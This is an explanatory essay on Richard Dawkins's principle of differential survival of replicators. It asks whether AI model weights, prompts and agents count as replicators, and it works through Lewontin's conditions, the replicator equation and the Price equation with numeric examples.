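# Dawkins's principle of differential survival of replicating entities and its application to evolving artificial agents

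## Dawkins's principle and the terms it needs

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the zoologist Richard Dawkins proposed the differential survival of replicating entities as a law of all life, on Earth or anywhere else. A replicating entity, or replicator, is something that is copied, such as a gene. Differential survival means that some kinds of replicator leave more lasting copies than others. On this view, the natural selection that Charles Darwin described among animals and plants is one case of a more general process. The book is mainly about that case, and in particular about why animals sometimes harm and sometimes help one another.

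The principle does not mention DNA, so it could apply to other replicating entities, and AI systems are an obvious candidate. Engineers copy AI systems, change the copies, keep the ones that work and delete the rest. Whether AI systems evolve in Dawkins's sense depends on how the copying happens and on who or what selects the survivors. Researchers disagree about what such evolution would produce.

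### The wording of 1976

The principle appears in the book's eleventh chapter, *Memes* (1976), which is otherwise about human culture. Physicists suppose that their laws hold throughout the accessible universe, and Dawkins asks whether biology has any principle that applies as widely. He imagines astronauts finding life that uses silicon instead of carbon, or ammonia instead of water, or life that involves no chemistry and runs on electronic circuits. He admits that he does not know what all these creatures would have in common, but if he had to, he would bet on the law "that all life evolves by the differential survival of replicating entities". He adds that DNA happens to be the replicating entity that prevails on our planet.

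Dawkins bets that life, wherever it exists, evolved by the differential survival of replicators. Nobody can check this at present, since biologists have only one example of life to study. A few lines later he reasons in the other direction, from replicators to evolution. If other kinds of replicator exist, he writes, they will almost inevitably become the basis of an evolutionary process, given certain further conditions. This second claim is the one that bears on AI, because people can build replicators and watch what happens. The claim depends heavily on the "further conditions", which the passage does not list but which biologists and philosophers have spelled out formally elsewhere.

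Dawkins has restated the principle several times. In the 30th anniversary edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (2006) holds that individual bodies did not have to exist, and that the replicator is the only kind of entity that must exist for life to arise. In an interview, *This Is My Vision Of "Life"* (2015), he describes natural selection as a process in which some pieces of coded information outlast others, and he counts only information that has the "power to influence its probability of being replicated". This condition improves on the 1976 version, because a replicator whose make-up has no effect on how many copies it leaves may still become common or rare through luck rather than selection.

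### From stable molecules to competing replicators

Dawkins explains the reasoning behind the principle in chapter 2, *The replicators*, through a story about the chemistry of the early Earth. He calls the story speculative and simplified, and the argument needs only its general outline. The story begins before anything copies itself. The universe is full of stable things, which are collections of atoms that last long enough, or appear often enough, to deserve a name. The Matterhorn counts as stable because it lasts, and raindrops do because new ones keep forming. Atoms that fall into a stable pattern tend to stay in it, so the patterns we find are stable ones. Dawkins calls this the survival of the stable and treats Darwin's survival of the fittest as a special case of it.

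The survival of the stable cannot by itself explain complex organisms. Shaking atoms together may yield a molecule of a few dozen atoms, but the whole age of the universe would be too short to produce a human being that way. Something has to preserve partial successes and build on them, and in Dawkins's account a molecule that acts as a template does this. Such a molecule could be a long chain of several sorts of building block, drifting in water where loose blocks are plentiful. If each block attracts others of its own sort, loose blocks stick to the chain in matching order, join up, and split away as a second chain, which is also a template. (In DNA, each block attracts a partner of a different sort, so the first copy is a kind of negative, and copying the negative restores the original.) Dawkins concedes that the first such molecule was an exceedingly improbable accident, but it had to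 happen only once in hundreds of millions of years.

The phrase "copies of itself" is loose, and chemists have objected to it. Chemistry World's *Why Richard Dawkins' The selfish gene is only part of the story* doubts that anyone has ever observed a gene, as an autonomous unit, make an exact copy of itself, though it grants that molecular replicators exist. This seems right about modern genes, which depend on the rest of the cell to copy them. The objection doesn't undermine the principle as long as "replicator" means anything that is copied, by whatever machinery, and Dawkins defined the word that broadly in 1982.

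No copying process is perfect. Dawkins compares replication to scribes copying the Gospels by hand. Mistakes stay small while every scribe works from the original, but they accumulate once scribes copy from copies. Copying errors likewise filled the early seas with several varieties of replicator, all descended from one ancestor. Dawkins gives three qualities that would have made some varieties more numerous than others: longevity, which is how long a molecule lasts before it breaks up; fecundity, which is how fast it makes copies; and copying fidelity, which is how accurately it makes them.

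A small model with invented numbers allows these qualities to be compared. In each round, every molecule makes *f* copies and has a probability *s* of lasting into the next round. A fraction *u* of the copies contain a mistake and so no longer belong to the variety. The expected size of the variety is therefore multiplied by *s* + *f*(1 − *u*) each round. Starting from 100 molecules, ten rounds give the following results.

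| Variety | Chance of lasting (*s*) | Copies per round (*f*) | Error rate (*u*) | Growth per round | Number after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.40 | about 2,900 |
| Longer-lived | 0.75 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.65 | about 15,000 |
| Faster | 0.50 | 2 | 0.10 | 2.30 | about 414,000 |
| More accurate | 0.50 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.49 | about 5,400 |

Raising *s* from 0.50 to 0.75 doubles a molecule's expected life from two rounds to four and makes the final count about five times higher. Doubling the copying speed makes the final count more than a hundred times higher. These ratios depend on the starting values, but the larger effect of copying speed agrees with Dawkins's view that fecundity must have mattered more than longevity. In his example, a type A molecule makes a copy once a week and a type B molecule makes one once an hour, and B soon far outnumbers A even if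 A lives much longer.

The error rates in the table, one mistake in ten and one in a hundred, are also his. Here the more accurate variety's advantage is less than twofold after ten rounds, but it compounds. After fifty rounds, that variety would outnumber the baseline by more than twenty to one, because each faulty copy also means losing all the descendants it would have had.

Dawkins addresses an apparent paradox. Evolution needs copying errors, yet selection favours replicators that make few of them. He answers that nothing is trying to evolve. Errors keep happening because no replicator copies perfectly, and evolution results from those errors.

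None of the counts in the table could keep rising, because the building blocks would run short and the varieties would start to compete. Suppose the water can hold only 1,000 molecules and starts with 500 of the baseline variety and 500 of the more accurate one. Faulty copies fall apart, and crowding removes both varieties at the same rate. After ten rounds there are about 650 accurate molecules and 350 baseline ones. The baseline variety is heading for extinction, even though its molecules copy as well as they did before.

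Dawkins argues that improvement was cumulative from then on. Any miscopying that made a variety more stable, or made its rivals less stable, tended to persist and multiply. Some molecules may have broken up their rivals and used the pieces as building blocks. Others may have acquired a protective wall of protein, which Dawkins suggests was the origin of the first living cells. He calls such containers survival machines and, in later work, vehicles. A vehicle, such as an animal's body, interacts with its environment as a unit, and its success determines which replicators leave copies.

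### What "selfish" means

Dawkins defines altruism and selfishness by the effects of behavior and stresses that motives are irrelevant. An entity behaves altruistically if it raises another's welfare at the expense of its own, and selfishly if it does the opposite, where "welfare" means chances of survival. Calling genes selfish is a figure of speech. The chapter on memes explains that "genes are trying to increase their numbers" is shorthand for saying that the genes whose effects we see around us tend to be those whose effects increased their numbers. A selfish replicator is therefore one whose effects raise the number of its own copies relative to its rivals.

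Selfish genes need not build selfish animals. A worker bee that stings a honey robber usually tears out its own organs and dies. Brown (2026), in *Not selfish — and not really genes*, explains that a gene for stinging can still spread because the queen survives to lay more eggs that carry it. Brown also complains that Dawkins uses "selfish" in a second sense, for anything with a distinct identity that selection can act on, and that a separate word would have prevented a lot of confusion. The complaint is fair, because a reader who confuses the second sense with the everyday one will expect every replicator to behave ruthlessly, when selection requires only that a replicator affect the number of its copies.

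The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the mathematics behind the bee example in the 1960s. A gene can spread through help to siblings, nephews and cousins as well as offspring, because all of these relatives may carry copies of it. Suppose a rare gene leads its bearer to die while saving three full siblings. Each sibling has an even chance of having inherited the gene, so the act destroys one copy and saves one and a half on average, a net gain in copies even though the bearer dies.

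Dawkins adopted the biologist George C. Williams's view, set out in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), that selection preserves genes in the long run. Bodies die, and sexual reproduction breaks up each body's combination of genes, but copies of single genes persist. This view opposed the then popular idea that animals act for the good of their species. Dawkins argues that in a group whose members all make sacrifices, an individual that makes none is more likely to survive and breed. Its offspring tend to inherit the trait, and after some generations such individuals take over the group. Groups do die out, but too slowly to reverse this.

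How much of the theory to credit to Dawkins is a matter of taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* treats much of his writing on replicators as an extension of Williams's work, combined with Hamilton's and with ideas from the study of animal behaviour. The philosopher Samir Okasha (2026) argues in *The Selfish Gene at 50* that many of Dawkins's insights have stood up to the criticism and to fifty years of new biology.

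### Universal Darwinism

Dawkins's 1983 paper "Universal Darwinism" gave its name to the wider programme of applying Darwin's theory beyond the life we know. The paper makes a stronger claim than his 1976 bet. As Tim Lewens reports in *Universal Darwinism* (2021), Dawkins claimed that only Darwinian selection could, even in principle, explain why adaptive complexity exists. Adaptive complexity is the kind of organisation found in an eye or a wing, where many parts fit together to do something useful.

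Dawkins argues by elimination. In a 1989 note to the chapter on memes, he says he has shown that every alternative to Darwinism ever suggested is in principle incapable of explaining organised complexity. After one critic called the argument philosophical, Dawkins replied that laboratory and field work can cover only life as we have sampled it here, whereas an argument from principle, if correct, applies to life everywhere. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the argument doesn't rule out an alternative that nobody has thought of.

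Lewens, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, tests the claim on examples from evolutionary biology, cultural evolution and machine learning, and reaches a weaker one. In the fuller abstract of his talk, the Cambridge Philosophical Society's *Universal Darwinism*, he argues that wherever there is an adapted system, variation and selection must have worked together "at some point" in its past. That wording seems to allow for a thermostat, which suits its purpose because people designed it. Selection had already shaped those people, so the thermostat's own ancestors need not have competed.

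Dawkins has also warned against taking the programme too far. In the 1989 notes he doubts whether human culture has what is needed to start a form of Darwinism, and says his aim with memes was to show that genes are not the only possible replicators. *Richard Dawkins warns about Universal Darwinism* (On Memetics, 2014) quotes a 2008 newspaper article in which he objects to the "uncritical dragging of some garbled version of natural selection" into every field. So on Dawkins's own account, calling something a replicator does not settle whether it evolves.

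### Models, weights and agents

To ask that question about AI systems, we need to know their parts. A model is a large mathematical function that turns an input into an output. A language model computes how likely each possible next fragment of a text is. A program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce sentences. The weights are the numbers inside the function, often many billions, that determine how the model behaves.

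Training sets a model's weights. A program runs the model on an example, measures the error in its output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a finished model through further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to suit it to a particular use. A prompt is the text that a user or a program supplies when the model runs. It affects what the model does on that occasion but leaves the weights unchanged.

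An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools and takes actions toward a goal. The program that runs the loop is called the harness. It sends the model a prompt containing the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. If the model's output requests a tool, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the task is finished or a limit stops the loop. Many harnesses also store notes that serve as the agent's memory. Two agents with the same weights can therefore behave differently if their prompts, tools or notes differ.

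Training a leading model takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, but the result is a set of files, and copying it takes no more work than copying any other files of that size. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which a connection carrying ten gigabits a second can move in about two minutes. The copy is also exact. A computer can check this by calculating a checksum, a short number derived from every byte of a file, for the original and for the copy. If the two checksums match, the files are, for all practical purposes, identical. But running the copy takes chips, memory and electricity, which are in limited supply, much as building blocks were in Dawkins's primeval seas.

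Model weights are copied far more accurately than the early molecules Dawkins described, which made a mistake one time in ten or in a hundred. But exact copying produces no new varieties. In Dawkins's account, variation came from copying errors, whereas nearly all variation in AI systems comes from people and programs that retrain the weights, rewrite the prompt or rebuild the harness.

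## What counts as a replicator, in biology and in AI systems

Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". This includes genes, tunes, printed pages and the files that hold a model's weights. Because the definition also includes many things that will never evolve, Dawkins further classified replicators by whether they influence their own chance of being copied and whether their line of copies could continue indefinitely.

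### Four kinds of replicator

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) sets out the classification of replicators, drawing on a summary by the philosopher Robert Brandon. An active replicator influences its own chance of leaving copies, as a gene does when its proteins affect the body. A passive replicator has no such influence; the book's example is a section of DNA that cells never transcribe into RNA. A germ-line replicator, such as a gene in a sperm or egg cell, could be the ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies. A dead-end replicator can have only a limited number of descendants. Most genes in a human body are dead ends because their cells divide a finite number of times.

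| | Germ-line | Dead-end |
|---|---|---|
| Active | A gene in an egg cell that affects how well the offspring will see | A gene in an immune cell that affects how tightly the cell binds to a virus, and so how much the cell multiplies |
| Passive | Untranscribed DNA in an egg cell | The same untranscribed DNA in a skin cell |

Selection can work on dead-end replicators, as it does in immune cells. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the genes behind these cells' antibodies mutate at a very high rate. Cells that happen to recognise an invader multiply, and the fit between antibody and invader improves as the immune response continues. These improvements are lost when the body dies. Only active germ-line replicators can accumulate adaptations over an unlimited number of generations.

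Brandon adds that a replicator counts as germ-line if it has the potential for a long line of descendants. A gene in a sperm that never fertilises an egg is still a germ-line replicator, even though it leaves no copies.

### Vehicles and interactors

Genes mostly influence their chances of survival through bodies, which Dawkins calls vehicles. In his 2015 interview, he describes replicators and vehicles as units of selection in different senses. Replicators become more or less numerous, while a vehicle leaves no copies of itself but works to copy the replicators it inherited. He explains that an animal's body is such a coherent whole because all of its genes leave by the same route, in sperm or eggs, so whatever gets one of them into the next generation tends to help the others too. A virus in the same body may leave in a sneeze instead, and its effects can kill the animal.

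Biologists often argued at cross purposes about the unit of selection before they had separate words for two roles in the process. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) describes how Stephen Jay Gould objected to Dawkins that selection acts on whole organisms, not directly on single genes. Dawkins had argued that organisms are too short-lived to be the units of selection. The philosopher David Hull pointed out in 1980 that both descriptions could be correct. He kept the word "replicator" for an entity that passes on its structure, and introduced "interactor" for one that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than others. When moths in polluted regions became darker, the genes were the replicators and the moths were the interactors.

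Hull's term "interactor" is more general than Dawkins's "vehicle". A vehicle sounds like something that replicators build and ride in, which suits genes and animals but leaves out some cases. For example, certain stretches of DNA multiply within a genome because of their own chemical properties, whether or not they benefit the body, so they are both replicators and interactors. Dawkins wrote in 1994 that he had coined the term vehicle "not to praise it but to bury it". He had come to think that biologists could describe selection without vehicles, by following the effects of genes wherever those effects occur.

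### The injury test

Sexual reproduction breaks up every animal's combination of genes, so no sexual animal leaves a copy of itself. Some stick insects are harder to rule out as replicators, because they reproduce without mating and their daughters look just like them. Dawkins accepted that the whole genome of an asexual animal is a replicator, but he denied that the animal itself is one, because an organism cannot pass on changes to its body.

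This amounts to testing whether an injury is inherited. If a stick insect loses a leg, her daughters still hatch with six, but if a mutation alters the DNA in one of her eggs, the daughter from that egg and her offspring carry the mutation. The daughters look like their mother because they grew from copies of her genome, not because her body was copied.

In *Gene and Meme*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2024) writes that she was born with two fingers joined together and others unusually short, while her children have ordinary hands. She sees an advantage in copying the instructions for making something instead of the finished product, because one set of instructions can yield many products and accidents that befall a product are not passed on.

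Hull, unlike Dawkins, counted asexual organisms as replicators, and Godfrey-Smith agrees with Hull. Godfrey-Smith defines Y as a replicate of X if the two are similar in relevant respects and X helped to cause Y in a way that is responsible for the similarity. A bacterium that splits in two meets this condition. Thumbs reappear in every generation but do not meet it, because a parent's thumb does not explain the shape of the child's.

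Brandon raises a further difficulty for the injury test. He imagines a replicator that repairs itself, so damage to it need not show up in its copies. It would fail the test even though its copies would be accurate. Genes are partly like this, since cells find and repair many errors in their DNA. The test also lets through a few changes that it should exclude, because some organisms pass on epigenetic changes, which alter how cells use their genes without altering the DNA sequence.

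Godfrey-Smith offers a solution by treating things as replicators "with respect to some changes of state and not others". A gene is a replicator with respect to changes in its sequence that escape repair, but a stick insect's body is not one with respect to lost legs. The injury test then becomes a test of whether later copies will have a particular kind of change. This seems the right test for studying evolution, since selection can build only on changes that later copies inherit.

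### Pages, files, crystals, flames and prions

A photocopied page passes the test for anything visible on its surface, but not for the thickness of its paper. A coffee stain on the original, for example, appears on the copy and on a copy of the copy. The photocopier does all the copying, but Godfrey-Smith still counts the page as a replicator because the original is responsible for what the copy looks like. He remarks that "replicatee" would often be a better word.

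A computer file behaves in much the same way, but is copied far more accurately. If someone changes one character, every later copy of the changed file has the change, whereas a scratch on the disk's casing is not copied. A file can also take an indefinitely large number of forms, and a computer copies them all equally well. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, whose scheme Godfrey-Smith discusses, call anything of this sort an indefinite hereditary replicator, and they claim that evolution can keep creating new things only with such replicators. A limited hereditary replicator can pass on only a restricted range of forms. A simple replicator makes more of its own kind but has no variations to pass on.

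A salt crystal is at best a simple replicator. It grows as sodium and chloride ions settle onto its surface in a regular pattern, and a fragment of it can start another crystal. But the new crystal would have been a cube even without a parent. *Selfish Genes And Selfish Memes* (2007) reprints a passage in which Dawkins explains that salt crystals tend to be cubes because this is a stable way of packing the ions together. Chipping a corner off the parent does not make the new crystal grow with a chipped corner. Other substances can crystallise in two or more arrangements, and a seed crystal may determine which one grows. Such a crystal passes on one of a few possible states, which makes it a limited hereditary replicator.

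A flame spreads more readily than a crystal and can pass from candle to candle as long as there are candles to light. But the colour and size of each flame depend on its own wick, fuel and air. Copper salts can turn a flame green, but an ordinary candle lit from it will burn yellow. Because flames don't pass on their variations, selection cannot accumulate changes in them. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's basic definition would exclude flames for another reason. It requires that a replicator arise only where one of its kind already exists, and a spark can start a fire. Godfrey-Smith finds this requirement too strong in some cases and too weak in others. It would admit the enzymes that cells use to make proteins, because making more of these enzymes requires some that already exist.

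A prion is an abnormally folded protein molecule that, on contact, makes normal molecules of the same protein fold the same way. Godfrey-Smith thinks the traditional idea of replication fits prions well, even though a new prion need not contain any material from an old one. Prions only partly pass the injury test. An altered fold can spread from molecule to molecule, but an altered sequence of building blocks cannot, because the host's genes determine the sequence.

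### The parts of an AI system

An AI agent consists of several parts, and people copy them separately, so the injury test has to examine each part.

| Part | Example of a change | Do later copies have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning makes the model worse at French | Yes, every copy of the changed file does |
| Prompt | A user adds a sentence of instructions | Yes, if people reuse the edited text |
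| Harness code | A programmer introduces a bug | Yes, every installation of the changed code does |
| Memory file | The agent records a wrong telephone number | Only if the operator copies the notes as well |
| Running instance | A tool returns garbled text halfway through a task | No, if a new instance starts from the original files; yes, if the operator duplicates the text so far |

The weights are the part of an AI system least like anything in an animal. An animal's behaviour depends on connections in its brain that change as it learns, but its offspring grow new brains from copies of its genes. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and copying the file copies those changes. If fine-tuning damages the model's French, every copy of the damaged file is equally bad at French, as if a stick insect that had lost a leg produced five-legged daughters. Biologists call this the inheritance of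 acquired characteristics.

It doesn't follow that the weights are always the replicator, or that they are ever the whole vehicle. A file of weights does nothing until a computer runs it, and what meets the world is an agent in which weights, prompt, harness, notes and hardware work together. Which of these is the replicator depends on what people copy:

- If a company copies the weights into many different products, the weights are the replicator and each agent is a vehicle.
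- If an operator duplicates a whole agent, including its notes and the text of its unfinished task, replicator and vehicle coincide, apart from the hardware.
- If a developer deletes the weights and trains a new model with the same training code and data, the code and data are the replicator. Any damage that the old weights suffered is gone, as with the lost leg.
- If users pass around a prompt and paste it into models from several companies, the prompt is the replicator and all of those agents are vehicles for it.

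Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is harder to classify. The second model can pick up a change in how the first answers questions, though perhaps imperfectly, but not a change to the first model's weights that leaves its outputs the same. The two models' weights may differ in number and arrangement anyway. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case in birds. A young bird hears a song, stores it in its brain and later sings it to others, so the song alternates between sound and brain structures. He accepts that some things of this kind are replicators, but warns that the concept fits less well as the path from original to copy becomes more complicated. The same caution seems appropriate for distillation.

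The parts of an agent also lack the shared route into the next generation that, for Dawkins, makes an animal's genes work together. A prompt can spread among users of rival models whether or not it benefits the model running it. A piece of harness code can outlast every model it was written for. When a company sells weights, prompt and harness as one product, however, they succeed or fail together, and the agent is more like an animal's body.

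### Models that people copy because they are useful

A model can be an active replicator even though engineers decide whether to copy it and computers do the copying. The definition requires only that a replicator influence its chance of being copied, and genes don't carry out their own copying either. Engineers copy a model because it does something they want. If they test two versions and keep the one that writes better code, that version is an active replicator because the difference in weights led to the difference in copying.

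Dawkins built a program with the same structure in the 1980s. It drew each figure, which he called a biomorph, from nine numbers, which he called genes. The program displayed a parent surrounded by fourteen offspring, each with slightly changed numbers, and the user clicked on the one to breed from. The numbers affected their own chances of being copied only through the user's taste. Dawkins nonetheless intended the program to demonstrate the power of cumulative selection, and users bred figures that looked like insects and flowers.

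A model is an active replicator only with respect to differences that affect whether people copy it. Two versions may differ in millions of weights but behave alike. If an engineer keeps one because it comes first in a list of files, those differences are passive. A model may also spread because it is cheap or because its maker has a good reputation, and a rival with quite different weights might have spread just as far.

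*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, stresses that people select AI systems by planning ahead and choosing traits they find desirable, such as docility. It contrasts this with AI systems that reproduce without human supervision. Whether people do the selecting strongly affects which traits will spread, but being selected by people does not make the models passive, just as dog breeding does not make a dog's genes passive.

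Whether a copy of a model is germ-line or dead-end depends largely on its owner. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a model on its servers, wipes them when a newer model is ready, and makes all further copies and fine-tuned versions from a master file. The server copies are like the genes in a liver cell, and the master file is like the genes in an egg. But a liver cell has no natural way to become an egg, while every server copy is complete and could start a new line if someone moved it to another computer. If potential is what counts, as Brandon holds, all thousand copies are germ-line replicators, and only the company's access controls keep their lines short. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can continue the line.

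### Dawkins on computers and AI

In a 1989 note to *The Selfish Gene*, which Quotables (2018) transcribes, Dawkins calls it "obviously predictable" that electronic computers would come to host self-replicating patterns of information. He mentions machines wired together to exchange electronic mail, and owners who pass floppy discs around. He classes the self-replicating patterns as memes, his word for replicators in human culture.

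Dawkins's essay *Viruses of the Mind* describes the cell nucleus as a paradise for DNA, full of fast and accurate duplicating machinery, and calls it unsurprising that DNA parasites thrive there. Computers likewise copy harmful files as accurately as useful ones.

Dawkins's remarks on AI in 2026 mostly concern consciousness. In May he published *When Dawkins met Claude* (2026), an essay about his conversations with Anthropic's language model, in which he asks what more a machine would have to do to convince people that it is conscious. ForkLog reports that he also asked why natural selection produced conscious brains instead of competent zombies, if an unconscious system can be as competent as Claude. Later that month he had second thoughts, partly because chatbots express doubt about being conscious. He still likened Claude and ChatGPT to HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*,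 according to 1News' *Richard Dawkins likens AI to sci-fi* (2026). These remarks compare what AI systems and evolved organisms can do and perhaps feel, so the 1989 note remains a better guide to how he might classify AI systems' files.

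## When differential survival produces adaptation

A replicator can become very common without evolving. If a company runs ten thousand identical copies of a model for a year, the copies will be no better at anything when the year ends. Dawkins's claim that replicators almost inevitably become the basis of an evolutionary process therefore depends on further conditions. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out such conditions six years before *The Selfish Gene*, and other researchers worked out how fast selection can change a population and when copying errors undo its effects.

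### Persistence, copying and adaptation

Suppose a server has room for 1,000 programs and starts with 500 sturdy ones and 500 fragile ones. Each hour, a sturdy program has a 10% chance of crashing and a fragile one has a 50% chance.

If nothing replaces the crashed programs, about 295 sturdy programs and 16 fragile ones remain after five hours. Sturdy programs have risen from 50% to 95% of the total, purely because they last longer. But the total keeps falling until the server is empty.

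If the operator replaces each crashed program with a new one and tosses a coin to decide its kind, the server stays full. The share of sturdy programs rises to about 83% and then stops, because the operator is then adding programs of each kind as fast as they crash. Sturdy programs still last longer, but this has no effect on what the new programs are like.

If the operator fills each gap by copying a surviving program picked at random, the sturdy share reaches 95% after five hours and 99.7% after ten, and the server stays full. This is differential survival of replicators in Dawkins's sense, because sturdy programs are more likely to survive and be copied, and their copies are sturdy too.

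Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, uses the term "culling" for differential survival without replacement, and asks whether it counts as natural selection. Culling changes how common each type is, and textbooks often define evolution as a change in gene frequencies. He concludes that culling is part of natural selection but not enough alone, and he sees no point in drawing an exact boundary.

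None of these procedures yields a program sturdier than the ones the server started with. The kind of adaptation that interested Dawkins needs new variants, and it needs selection to preserve each improvement until the next one arises. Suppose a program could be improved in ten ways, and copying introduces any particular improvement once in 1,000 copies. All ten would appear together in about one copy in 10³⁰. If each improvement takes over the population before the next one appears, about 10,000 copies are enough to supply all ten, even if they have to come in a fixed order. Spreading the improvements through the population takes many more copies than that, but still far fewer than 10³⁰.

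### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduces Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity). He writes that the population will evolve as long as all three hold.

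The principles apply widely because they specify so little. Lewontin requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, which could come from genes, other material in the cell or culture. He does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still change in relative numbers if one divides faster. He concludes that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, including molecules and whole populations.

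The conditions are easier to understand if we remove them one at a time. Suppose an operator runs 100 coding agents and, each week, deletes the 50 that completed the fewest tasks and copies the other 50.

- Without variation, all the agents are identical. Some complete more tasks than others through luck, but the operator replaces the unlucky agents with copies that are exactly the same.
- Without differences in fitness, the agents vary but the operator ignores their results and draws lots. The shares of the varieties drift at random. One variety may eventually take over, but it is as likely to be a bad one as a good one of the same initial size.
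- Without heredity, the operator keeps the best 50 for a while but builds every new agent from scratch with random settings. The survivors are better than average, but the newcomers are no better than the first week's agents. Once the old agents wear out or the operator retires them, the gain is gone.

Lewontin describes an experiment that met the three conditions with only a few ingredients. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and added RNA as a template. The enzyme occasionally made mistakes, and some of the resulting variants copied faster than the original. One variant resisted a chemical that slows RNA copying. With the chemical present, the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes, so from equal numbers, the variant would have outnumbered the original by more than 40,000 to one after an hour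 of unlimited growth. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. A variant's fitness therefore depends on its environment.

Lewontin later restated the principles and called them "necessary as well as sufficient", in a passage that the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes. The later version is an improvement because it requires the trait to be heritable, rather than fitness itself. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which height is inherited and tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, but height has no effect on success in the next. Average height rises even though fitness is not heritable.

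Another problem with the later version is that it measures fitness by the number of offspring and ignores timing. Suppose type A individuals split in two every day and type B individuals every two days. Each parent leaves two offspring, but after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. For programs that copy themselves in seconds or hours, fitness has to be a rate per unit of time.

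The later wording also fails to exclude accidents. If the agents that write the best code also write long comments, an operator who selects for good code will also get longer comments, an effect biologists call hitchhiking. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait help cause differences in reproduction. An operator who found that agents had become more secretive, for example, would need to know whether secrecy had helped them get copied or had only accompanied another trait that did.

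Lewontin does not require variation to be random. Selection can act on variants that someone designed to work, though it then explains less of the result, since the design explains part of it. Nor does he treat the difference between natural selection and selection by a breeder as important for the basic theory. AI systems that engineers deliberately modify and select can therefore meet his conditions.

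### The replicator equation

The effect of differences in fitness on a population follows from simple bookkeeping. Let *p* be a variety's share of a population of *N* members, and let *W* be the average number of members that each one contributes to the next round, counting itself if it survives. The variety has *p* × *N* members now and will have *p* × *N* × *W* in the next round. The whole population will have *N* × *W̄* members, where *W̄* is the average of *W* over everybody. Dividing the variety's new number by the new total gives the discrete replicator equation:

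new share = *p* × *W* / *W̄*

A variety gains share if its fitness is above the average and loses share if it is below. The average moves as well. As fitter varieties spread, *W̄* rises, and a variety that was once above average can start to decline. (Bayes's rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence has the same mathematical form.)

With only two varieties, dividing one share by the other cancels *W̄*, so each round multiplies the ratio of their shares by the ratio of their fitnesses. Suppose a new variant makes up 1% of the population and leaves 5% more copies per round than the old variety. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each round, so the variant reaches half the population when 1.05ᵗ = 99. This gives *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 rounds.

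The variant spreads slowly at first. It makes up about 10% of the population after 50 rounds, 50% after 94 and 99% after 188. If a company compares its agents once a week, the first 94 rounds take nearly two years. A program that completes a round every minute finishes them in about an hour and a half.

Larger advantages change a population much faster. In evening primroses, pollen with one version of a certain gene outcompetes pollen with the other version by 2.7 to 1. Lewontin calculates that, if nothing opposed this, the losing version would become ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. He infers that biologists should hardly ever find both versions of such a gene in nature, unless selection among whole plants favours the version that loses among pollen grains.

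The equation gives expected shares, so it is accurate for large numbers but not for a single new variant, because chance matters more when there are few copies. If the number of copies each individual leaves follows a Poisson distribution, a lone variant with a 5% advantage dies out about nine times in ten. A useful change may therefore have to arise many times before it spreads.

The equation also has no term for innovation. A variety whose share is zero stays at zero, so the equation describes the sorting of existing varieties and assumes that they are copied perfectly.

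### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in the early 1970s that takes imperfect copying into account. It follows the average value of a trait instead of the share of a variety. Let *Z* be an individual's score on the trait, *Z̄* the population's average score, and *w* the individual's fitness divided by the average fitness. Let Δ*Z* be the difference between the average score of an individual's copies and its own score. The change in the population's average from one round to the next is

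Δ*Z̄* = Cov(*w*, *Z*) + E_w(Δ*Z*)

The selection term, Cov(*w*, *Z*), is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive if individuals with high scores tend to leave more copies, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no overall tendency. The transmission term, E_w(Δ*Z*), is the average change in the trait during copying. It gives more weight to individuals that leave more copies, because more of the next round inherits their changes.

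*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation by splitting a round into two steps. In the first, the shares change as in the replicator equation while all scores stay the same, which gives the selection term. In the second, copies replace the parents, and any difference between the copies' scores and their parents' scores gives the transmission term.

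Suppose there are 100 agents with trait scores of 0, 1 or 2, and agents with higher scores leave more copies.

| Trait score | Agents now | Copies per agent | Agents in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 1.2 | 36 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | | 116 |

The average score is 0.70 at the start. With perfect copying, it rises to (36 × 1 + 30 × 2) / 116, or about 0.83, so the selection term is +0.13 and the transmission term is zero. If each copy instead scores 0.2 lower than its parent on average, the selection term stays at +0.13 but the transmission term is −0.20. The average then falls to about 0.63, even though selection favours the trait. For the trait to increase, the average loss from copying would have to be less than 0.13 per round. Copying a file loses nothing, but a distilled model might easily score lower than the original.

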